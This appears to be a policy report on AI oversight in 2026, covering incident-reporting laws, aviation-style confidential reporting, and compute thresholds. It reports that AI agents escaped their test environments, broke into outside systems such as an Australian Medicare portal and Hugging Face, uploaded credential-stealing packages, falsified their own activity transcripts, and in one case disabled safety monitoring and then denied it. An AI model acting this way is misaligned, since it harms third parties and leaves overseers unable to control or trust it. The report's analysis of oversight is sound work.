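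The D.C. Circuit's reasoning matters for oversight because it relied on Anthropic's ability to change Claude's behaviour through training. Every developer has that ability, and a safety regulator would want developers to use it. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

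Nothing in either ruling suggests that officials used information from safety monitoring against Anthropic, so the case is only indirect evidence against collection. But Emil Michael, who wrote the memo, is now building the incident-reporting system for the Super Intelligence Force. A developer with a near miss to report will have to consider how Michael might use the information. Employees may also become more careful about what they say. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks.

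A defence bill before Congress in July would have banned designating domestic companies for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). A monitoring law should include a similar ban that also protects companies that report incidents honestly or criticise the regulator.

### The vulnerable-world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for much more surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials.

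Punishment would not protect such a world. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 such people, and the threat of prison would not deter some of them. Bostrom concluded that survival might require extremely effective preventive policing. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, while computers checked the recordings for signs of a forbidden weapon. He did not recommend building this system now and acknowledged that it could entrench tyranny, but he thought humanity might need the ability to set it up quickly.

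The argument is valid if such a technology exists and nothing less intrusive would stop it. Critics dispute both conditions, arguing that defences may improve along with weapons and that a government can sometimes control a scarce ingredient instead of watching everyone. For frontier AI, that ingredient is currently advanced chips. While that remains true, Bostrom's reasoning supports close monitoring of a few companies and their suppliers, but gives little support for reading users' conversations. It would support much broader monitoring if someone could train a dangerous model on a home computer.

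The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a stable world dictatorship would be a global catastrophe, and that better surveillance would make one easier to maintain. If he is right, universal monitoring lowers the risk of one disaster while raising the risk of another, and nobody can confidently calculate the net effect.

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, has long argued that mass surveillance is bad at finding rare plots. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and 100 of them are planning a massacre. A system that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand would flag about a million innocent people, roughly 10,000 for every plotter. Better AI weakens this objection. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent user in a million, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people, or ten for every plotter, and police could investigate them all.

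But the same improvement makes surveillance more dangerous in the wrong hands. During COINTELPRO, agents had to listen to tapes and read letters, which limited how many people the FBI could follow. A model that could spot a weapons plot in a billion conversations could also find everyone who planned to attend a protest. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) argues that intelligence agencies' use of language models erodes the rules that protect Americans.

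### Testing the safeguards

Most proposals for limiting collection combine several safeguards, and each has a weakness that the others may cover.

If demands were independently reviewed before a company had to comply, the company could challenge an excessive one before a judge. Such review works best when someone argues against the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The surveillance court had approved the applications after hearing only from the government. A developer could oppose a demand for its own test results but might not fight hard for its users, so a demand for user logs should also go to a lawyer whose only job is to represent those users.

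Minimisation means collecting as little as possible, removing names and deleting what officials no longer need. It is the safeguard most likely to survive a change of government, because a new government cannot misuse records that do not exist. It has almost no drawback for compute totals and test results, but it has a real one for user logs, since an investigator who deletes conversations after a month may miss a pattern that takes a year to emerge. Removing names protects people less than it seems to, because they often identify themselves in what they write.

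Bans on secondary use would bar officials from using safety records for other purposes, such as tax investigations or contract disputes. Pulte's use of mortgage data shows why such bans matter. But they are easy to weaken, because legislators add exceptions for crimes and emergencies, and each exception seems reasonable on its own. A ban would be more effective if courts refused evidence obtained in breach of it and the company could sue.

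Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a power, but Section 702 shows that these dates can be a weak limit. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance continued under a one-year certification that a court had approved in March. The government now wants Congress to renew the law, and supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026) points out in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would probably demand reforms. An AI monitoring law could avoid part of this problem by requiring collection to stop on the expiry date, even if approvals remained in force.

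Technical checks could reduce the need for trust. A cloud provider's software could add up each customer's computing power and alert the regulator only when one passed the threshold, so officials would never see the other customers' names. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, go further by letting one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could prove that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations without disclosing its data or methods, although doing this for an entire frontier run would probably cost far too much at present.

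Such checks suit questions that officials can state exactly in advance, but they would be little help to a supervisor who suspects that managers are ignoring their own safety team. A government could therefore use automated checks for compute, require ordinary reports for test results, give staff a confidential way to talk to officials, and require a warrant for identifiable user logs. Officials would be somewhat less able to notice unexpected problems, especially misuse that appears only in conversations, and would have to rely on developers to find them.

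## Whether incidents reach authorities in time to act

Before an authority can respond to an incident, someone must notice what happened, report it to an office that can act, find the cause and decide what to do. In 2026, AI agents got into outside computer systems often enough to test each of these steps, mostly while their developers were testing or training them. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of such incidents. According to LawAI, by 24 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a government overseer, Britain's AI Security Institute, had all announced serious containment failures, in which an agent escaped the closed environment meant to hold it.

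### The incidents of 2026

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to authorities | Publication | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems | May | Unclear | No report to the EU AI Office | After the Hugging Face disclosure | Unclear |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | Taskforce and rapid review; AI safety law planned for 2027 |
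| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | July | Unclear | OpenAI told the EU AI Office | By August | California order, 18 September |
| Claude models enter outside systems in four Anthropic tests | Before September | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July to 9 September | European Commission questions by mid-October |
| Anthropic test model submits visa applications | Before mid-October | Unclear | By October | October | Super Intelligence Force warns all AI companies |
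| OpenAI's 19 published cases, which may overlap with the rows above | Mostly May and June | Unclear | Varied | By 16 October | European Commission questions by mid-October |

The count of 19 comes from Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Companies choose when to publish, and their announcements show when the public learned of an incident much more reliably than when the company did. A regulator enforcing a deadline would need to know when the company learned of it.

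The Medicare breach is the most fully documented incident because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November, at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the dates. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to access one government health agency's data, then got into a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

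The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, at least 29 more before it told the victim, and another nine before the officials who could organise a national response found out. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the second period, between OpenAI's discovery and its email to the victim. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day limit would have brought that email forward by two weeks and a 72-hour limit by 26 days.

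The direct harm seems to have been small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The delay was still risky, because anyone else who found the flaw that summer could have exploited it, and Services Australia could not repair a flaw it did not know about. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure. He said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

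Services Australia, a government agency with a round-the-clock security centre, apparently learned of the break-in only from OpenAI. This counts against the view that victims will raise the alarm.

Developers may also find it harder to notice incidents as agents get better at hiding what they did. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. In October OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), however, found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined. In those cases, a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet, and the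 models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first outlined the law's "trust but verify" approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise treats mandatory transparency as the right first step. Incident reports are one of the main ways the state can learn whether a company's safety practices have failed.

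| Law | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; stolen model weights or loss of control, if someone is hurt; deception by a model that clearly raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
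| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Largely the same | 72 hours | The state's new digital office, through an online portal | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; in the Commission's view, serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the Code of Practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

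In mid-2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law, SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. The main difference is that Illinois also requires large developers to undergo independent audits. An auditor who can read a company's logs might find an incident the company overlooked or decided not to report, so the audits could help with the step that took longest in the Medicare case.

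The American definitions are narrow. New York defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California uses almost the same figures. California legislators amended SB 53 to limit some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

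Reports also stay out of public view. New York exempts them from its public-records law. In California, the Legislature and the governor can see them, but companies may hide what they call trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) explains. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, and some reports would describe unrepaired weaknesses. But the state could publish the number of reports without discouraging candor or exposing those weaknesses. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where developers and the public file reports, gives no count. The first annual summary is due in 2027, and until then outsiders cannot tell how many reports, if any, the office has received.

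These state duties may not last in their present form. KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge or override some state AI laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three state laws let developers meet certain duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. A good federal reporting rule could therefore let developers complete one set of paperwork instead of three.

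### One breach under two laws

The Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of these definitions. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, and about 700 then joined the attack. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. No one had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

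SB 53 may also not have covered the breach because it applies only to models above a compute threshold, and OpenAI has not published enough to show whether the internal model mainly responsible exceeded it. The law's text, available on CounselStack, encourages reports for smaller models but does not require them.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU AI Office, though the AI Act's wording probably did not require it. LawAI explains that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the models they are built on. "Property" in that definition seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission tried to fill this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches in its guidelines, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI had also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document whose signatories agree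 to report such breaches.

OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, although some of the packages its agents uploaded tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach to the office. Its handling of these incidents suggests that the European reporting duty leaves too much to the company's judgement. OpenAI may have had an honest legal reason in each case, but a regulator that learns of only some incidents can miss a pattern.

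*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen a law it had once opposed. LawAI has proposed detailed amendments that would require developers to report events anyone can recognise, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls, even if no harm follows. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. Companies would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting them by failing to look.

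Wider definitions could produce too many reports. A developer that runs billions of tests will see agents get around some minor control every day, and a small state office could easily miss the one report that mattered. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. A sensible first step would be to require a report whenever an agent enters someone else's system. Such events are serious, fairly easy to define and still rare enough for officials to read every report.

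### Who investigates

An incident report under SB 53 only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a short description. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. The law does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand a technical investigation. Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a developer that does less assessment will have less to report. The state can still use its general investigative powers, but these were not designed for questions such as why an AI agent left its test environment.

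Private watchdogs can detect some violations where documents are public. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had promised. The group could notice that these were missing because companies have to publish their safety commitments, but it could not have noticed a missing incident report, because the public never sees those.

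California has mostly responded by preparing for the next incident. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom ordered new safety plans on 18 September and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he vetoed in 2024. Two months later, a state report recommended broader incident reporting, mandatory independent oversight and authority to order an emergency shutdown, a power that California officials still lack five months after the Hugging Face breach. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom now plans an order to help agencies implement such laws faster, before the Legislature has passed them.

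The European Commission can do more. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. The investigations would then begin about five months after the Hugging Face breach, which is quick for a European investigation but slow compared with the release of new models.

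Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over these incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. On a literal reading, a developer whose agent broke into a hospital's computers during such testing would have no obligations to the AI Office.

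The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that enters a stranger's server is certainly operating in those conditions. The developer could reply that it planned a closed test and that an accident does not change what kind of test it was. LawAI has a stronger argument that the Act covers the Hugging Face incident. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way. If Sol brings the incident under the Act, OpenAI's report has to cover the internal model too, because a report that omitted the model most responsible for the attack would be of little use.

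That answer fails when every model involved is internal. Developers increasingly use their most capable models inside the company first, so the exemption may cover the incidents a regulator would most want to hear about. LawAI suggests extending the reporting duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, but doubts whether the current Act allows this.

### Whether fear of punishment silences reporters

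A developer that reports an incident may face lawsuits, lost contracts and a hostile government. Suppose these would cost it $200 million. Suppose also that outsiders would uncover a concealed incident 10 percent of the time, and that the developer would then suffer the same $200 million loss plus a fine. If *q* is the chance of discovery, *C* the cost of exposure and *F* the fine, a company that cared only about money would report when

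*C* < *q* × (*C* + *F*)

With these figures, the fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion. California's $1 million penalty adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of concealing an incident. The EU's maximum fine would reach $1.8 billion only for a company with a turnover of at least $60 billion. But if outsiders uncovered half of all concealed incidents, a fine of just over $200 million would be enough. Better detection, through audits or protected employees, would therefore deter concealment more than a modest increase in fines.

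A regulator can also lower *C* by treating companies more gently when they report incidents. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. But this reassures companies only so much, because the Commission can still investigate what the report describes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed break-ins by their agents and may now face formal investigations, which could lead another company's lawyers to conclude that it is safer not to report.

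There is little evidence that fear has kept AI companies quiet. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident although California law did not require a report, and LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about RubyGems. Both the Australian prime minister and the Super Intelligence Force objected to late notice, which gives companies a reason to report sooner. But reported incidents are a biased sample because they exclude any that companies have hidden. Auditors could produce better evidence by comparing a company's internal logs with the reports it filed.

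### What aviation did about frightened pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the following year the FAA had NASA run the system instead. NASA understood aviation but had no power to punish anyone.

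A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip. Experienced analysts read the report and may call the reporter. They then remove identifying details and return the strip, so NASA keeps no record of who wrote the report. If the hazard is urgent, NASA sends an alert, without names, to the FAA or others who can fix it. The remaining reports can go into a public database for researchers and airlines.

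The system protects reporters in two ways. The FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

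The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received about two million reports, and NASA says that it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The volume of reports is good evidence that pilots trust the system, but it does not measure how many crashes the system has prevented. Researchers also cannot use it to measure how common a mistake is, because people choose what to report and some file mainly to protect their licences. Reports also do not guarantee action. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan airport before a helicopter and an airliner collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people.

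Copying aviation's reporting system for frontier AI would be difficult. Hundreds of thousands of people can file aviation reports, so removing a name usually hides the reporter. There are only about five frontier developers, so a description of the model or the test would often identify the company, and perhaps the team. Rivals would also study the alerts for clues about each other's research.

The protection also might not cover the incidents of 2026. Aviation's rules exclude crimes, and LawAI thinks prosecutors have a plausible but untested argument that the federal computer-hacking law applies to agents that break into outside systems. The owner of a hacked system could also still sue a company that had immunity from a regulator. A government could extend the protection, but it would then be shielding companies that harmed strangers, whereas aviation's rules mostly shield individuals whose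 honest mistakes hurt nobody.

The aviation model suits employees and near misses better. An engineer who sees an agent bypass a control but not reach any outside system could report it to a neutral body without exposing a colleague to punishment. That body could share the technical lesson after removing details that identify the company, or wait to share it until several firms had reported the same weakness. SB 53 already protects some employees who report dangers, but the Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed contractors from those protections.

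Airlines must also notify federal investigators immediately after an accident, and the voluntary system has never replaced that duty. AI law could likewise require notice when an agent enters an outside system, with penalties for delay, and allow confidential reports of near misses. Punishing companies and learning from their mistakes are different goals, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts a system's policy goal first among seven design choices.

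The US government has no obvious equivalent for AI of NASA, which collects aviation safety reports. Developers already have reasons to be wary of both the Commerce Department's testing centre and the reporting system that Emil Michael is building. A company might still report a serious breach to either of them, but an engineer would have little reason to risk reporting a minor near miss.

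## What compute data reveals about AI development

A developer has to buy or rent chips, house them and pay for electricity, so other companies also hold records of its computing power. An incident report, by contrast, exists only if a company decides to write one.

Chips are also easy to count at the source, because Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier models and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that regulators could use compute to predict as well as to track. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves as developers add computing power and data, so an official who knew the size of a training run could estimate roughly how good the model would be. Rules based on compute could also leave small companies alone, because only rich ones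 could afford the largest runs.

These advantages were greatest while developers improved their models mainly through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since found other ways to make models better, and compute figures have become harder to interpret.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Someone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate its pretraining compute with a simple formula:

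*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers that the model uses to process each piece of text), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations each parameter requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four.

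Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is just under the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 applies.

Developers rarely publish either number for their best models, so outsiders often estimate training compute from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed. The chips together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

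The accuracy of the hardware estimate depends on its assumptions. If the developer achieved 20 percent of top speed instead of 40, the run would take 58 days. Many chips also work about twice as fast when they store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, and an outsider may not know which format the developer chose.

In a year, the same cluster could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. An official who knows only the number of chips can therefore rule out a larger training run in that year, but cannot tell whether the developer trained one huge model, trained a dozen smaller ones, or used the chips mostly to answer customers' questions.

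### Where the figures come from

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | The size and purpose of each training run | Anything the developer leaves out or defines differently |
| Cloud records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Developers with their own data centres; customers who use several providers or a front company |
| Chip sales | How many chips each buyer received | Resale, smuggling and remote use |
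| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it and what for |
| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment and substations | Chips in existing buildings; everything that happens indoors |
| Power use | How large a data centre is and how hard it is working | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |

Developer reports are the only source that routinely connects chips to models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly makes this connection by publishing how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Without such a check, an official who received a compute total would have to trust the company's accounting.

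Cloud records suit the oversight of companies that rent their chips, at some cost to the privacy of other customers.

Power use offers a rough check on both. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster of 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. A company cannot easily hide a power connection that large from the utility, or the substation from satellites. The pattern of use may also help distinguish training from serving customers, because customer demand rises and falls with the working day, while a training run usually continues through the night. But a developer can fill quiet hours with other jobs, so a steady load is weak evidence of training.

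Location checks could supplement sales records for chips sold abroad. A trusted server would send a message to a chip and time the reply. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can be no more than 500 kilometres away. The chip would need a secret key to prove its identity. Otherwise, a computer near the server could reply in its place.

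To improve several of these sources at once, the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau track where American chips go, and that government and industry build one fully verifiable data centre to test the technology. The data centre seems the more important proposal, since most methods for checking what chips are doing have not yet been tested against an operator who wants to defeat them.

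### Megaspeed and the limits of counting chips

In October 2025 The New York Times reported that American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had split from a Chinese gaming company two years earlier. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, and officials wanted to know whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Megaspeed said it followed the law, and Nvidia said it had found no sign of anyone diverting the chips.

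Assuming each chip costs $40,000, including its share of a server, $2 billion would buy 50,000 chips. These could complete 10^26 operations in about 58 days if they performed like those in the example above, so a mistake about one customer could hide a frontier training run.

Nvidia's sales records would show a large sale to a company in Singapore whether the allegation was true or false. To learn more, an inspector would have to visit the data centres, but could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5 percent of the chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gone (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). The inspector would have to choose the serial numbers, and the operator could not be given time to borrow chips from elsewhere.

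Even a perfect inspection of a data centre's chips would not detect remote use. A company could keep all its chips in a Malaysian data centre and rent them over the internet to a laboratory in China, which the export rules then in force did not generally forbid. An analyst with the correct chip count and location would still underestimate how much computing power Chinese developers had. To identify the user, officials would need the data centre's customer records, and perhaps those of the customer's owner.

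### Compute thresholds since 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the first major attempt to require AI developers to report on the basis of compute. It set thresholds of 10^26 operations to train a model and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster's theoretical capacity, which equals the maximum speed of the 100,000 chips in the example. Companies above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, safety tests and security. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

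The EU set a lower threshold in its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The example cluster would perform that many operations in less than three days. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU AI Office has limited staff and can use it to decide where to look first.

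California's SB 53 returned to a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which counts reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining. According to the National Law Review, the law reserves its most demanding duties for developers that cross this threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power, as the California State Assembly analysis records, and instead asked the state's Department of Technology for yearly recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that the definitions apply to a company. That requirement favours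 a measure of compute over a vaguer test such as "dangerous capability", although the compute used in a secret training run is also hard to verify.

People in Washington also disagree about where to set the compute threshold. Anthropic's draft federal bill would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, warned in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

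### Kaplan's disclosure

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer described the frontier very differently. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that public estimates had usually been too high. Most of these models would therefore exceed a 10^25 threshold by less than a factor of ten, or fall below it. Sacks could still be right that cheaper computing will bring many start-ups over the threshold.

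*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes reinforcement learning, citing a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Anthropic therefore did not get below the threshold by leaving the later stages of training out of the count.

If Kaplan is right, most of the year's Claude models fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, so the duty to publish a safety report at release does not cover them. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models met that definition. This is possible because Kaplan said only "most", and Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks the company's largest models probably did meet it.

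Nesov's own estimates show how hard it is to estimate training compute from public clues. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 operations, based partly on what the models seemed to cost to run. After Kaplan's article, he cut his estimate of the hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000 and changed his mind about the number format. Nesov is a careful amateur. An intelligence agency would have better data but would face some of the same unknowns.

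### What efficiency does to a fixed threshold

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs roughly a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, if a worrying capability first appears in a model that took 10^26 operations to train, a developer could reach it a year later with about 1.7 × 10^25.

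| Years later | Compute needed for the same capability | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Over California's line? | Over the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 | On it | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 16,700 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 | No | No |

After two years, the requirement has fallen by a factor of 36, and a developer could reproduce the capability without crossing either line. A model trained just below California's line would then be as capable as one that would have needed 3.6 × 10^27 operations at the start. The table also assumes that chips get no faster; if they did, the developer would need even fewer of them.

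Legislators who want to keep a threshold current have to decide whether it should cover every model with the worrying capability or only the most advanced models, because a single number cannot do both for long. To cover every model with that capability, they would have to lower the threshold sixfold a year, and it would soon apply to universities and small companies. If they want to cover only the most advanced models, they might have to raise it as the leading developers build larger clusters. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the basic design choices that California still faces, and the state will probably have to address that question in its yearly review.

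Small developers might get less than the sixfold gain from the same ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by 10 percent in a run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in a run of 10^25. Companies also keep their best methods secret, at least for a while. Both factors suggest that dangerous capabilities will spread more slowly than the table implies, though neither would make a fixed threshold work indefinitely.

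### Compute spent after pretraining

Developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the approaches that worked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises Kaplan's evidence that this can improve a model without improving its pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, and the test settings varied, so small differences mean little, though the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss.

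The formula above leaves out this work. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has it generate 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions. Generating them takes two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^24 operations. Training the model on all of them would take another 2.4 × 10^25. This raises the total from 9.6 × 10^25, the estimate based on the model's training text, to 1.28 × 10^26, which puts the model over California's threshold.

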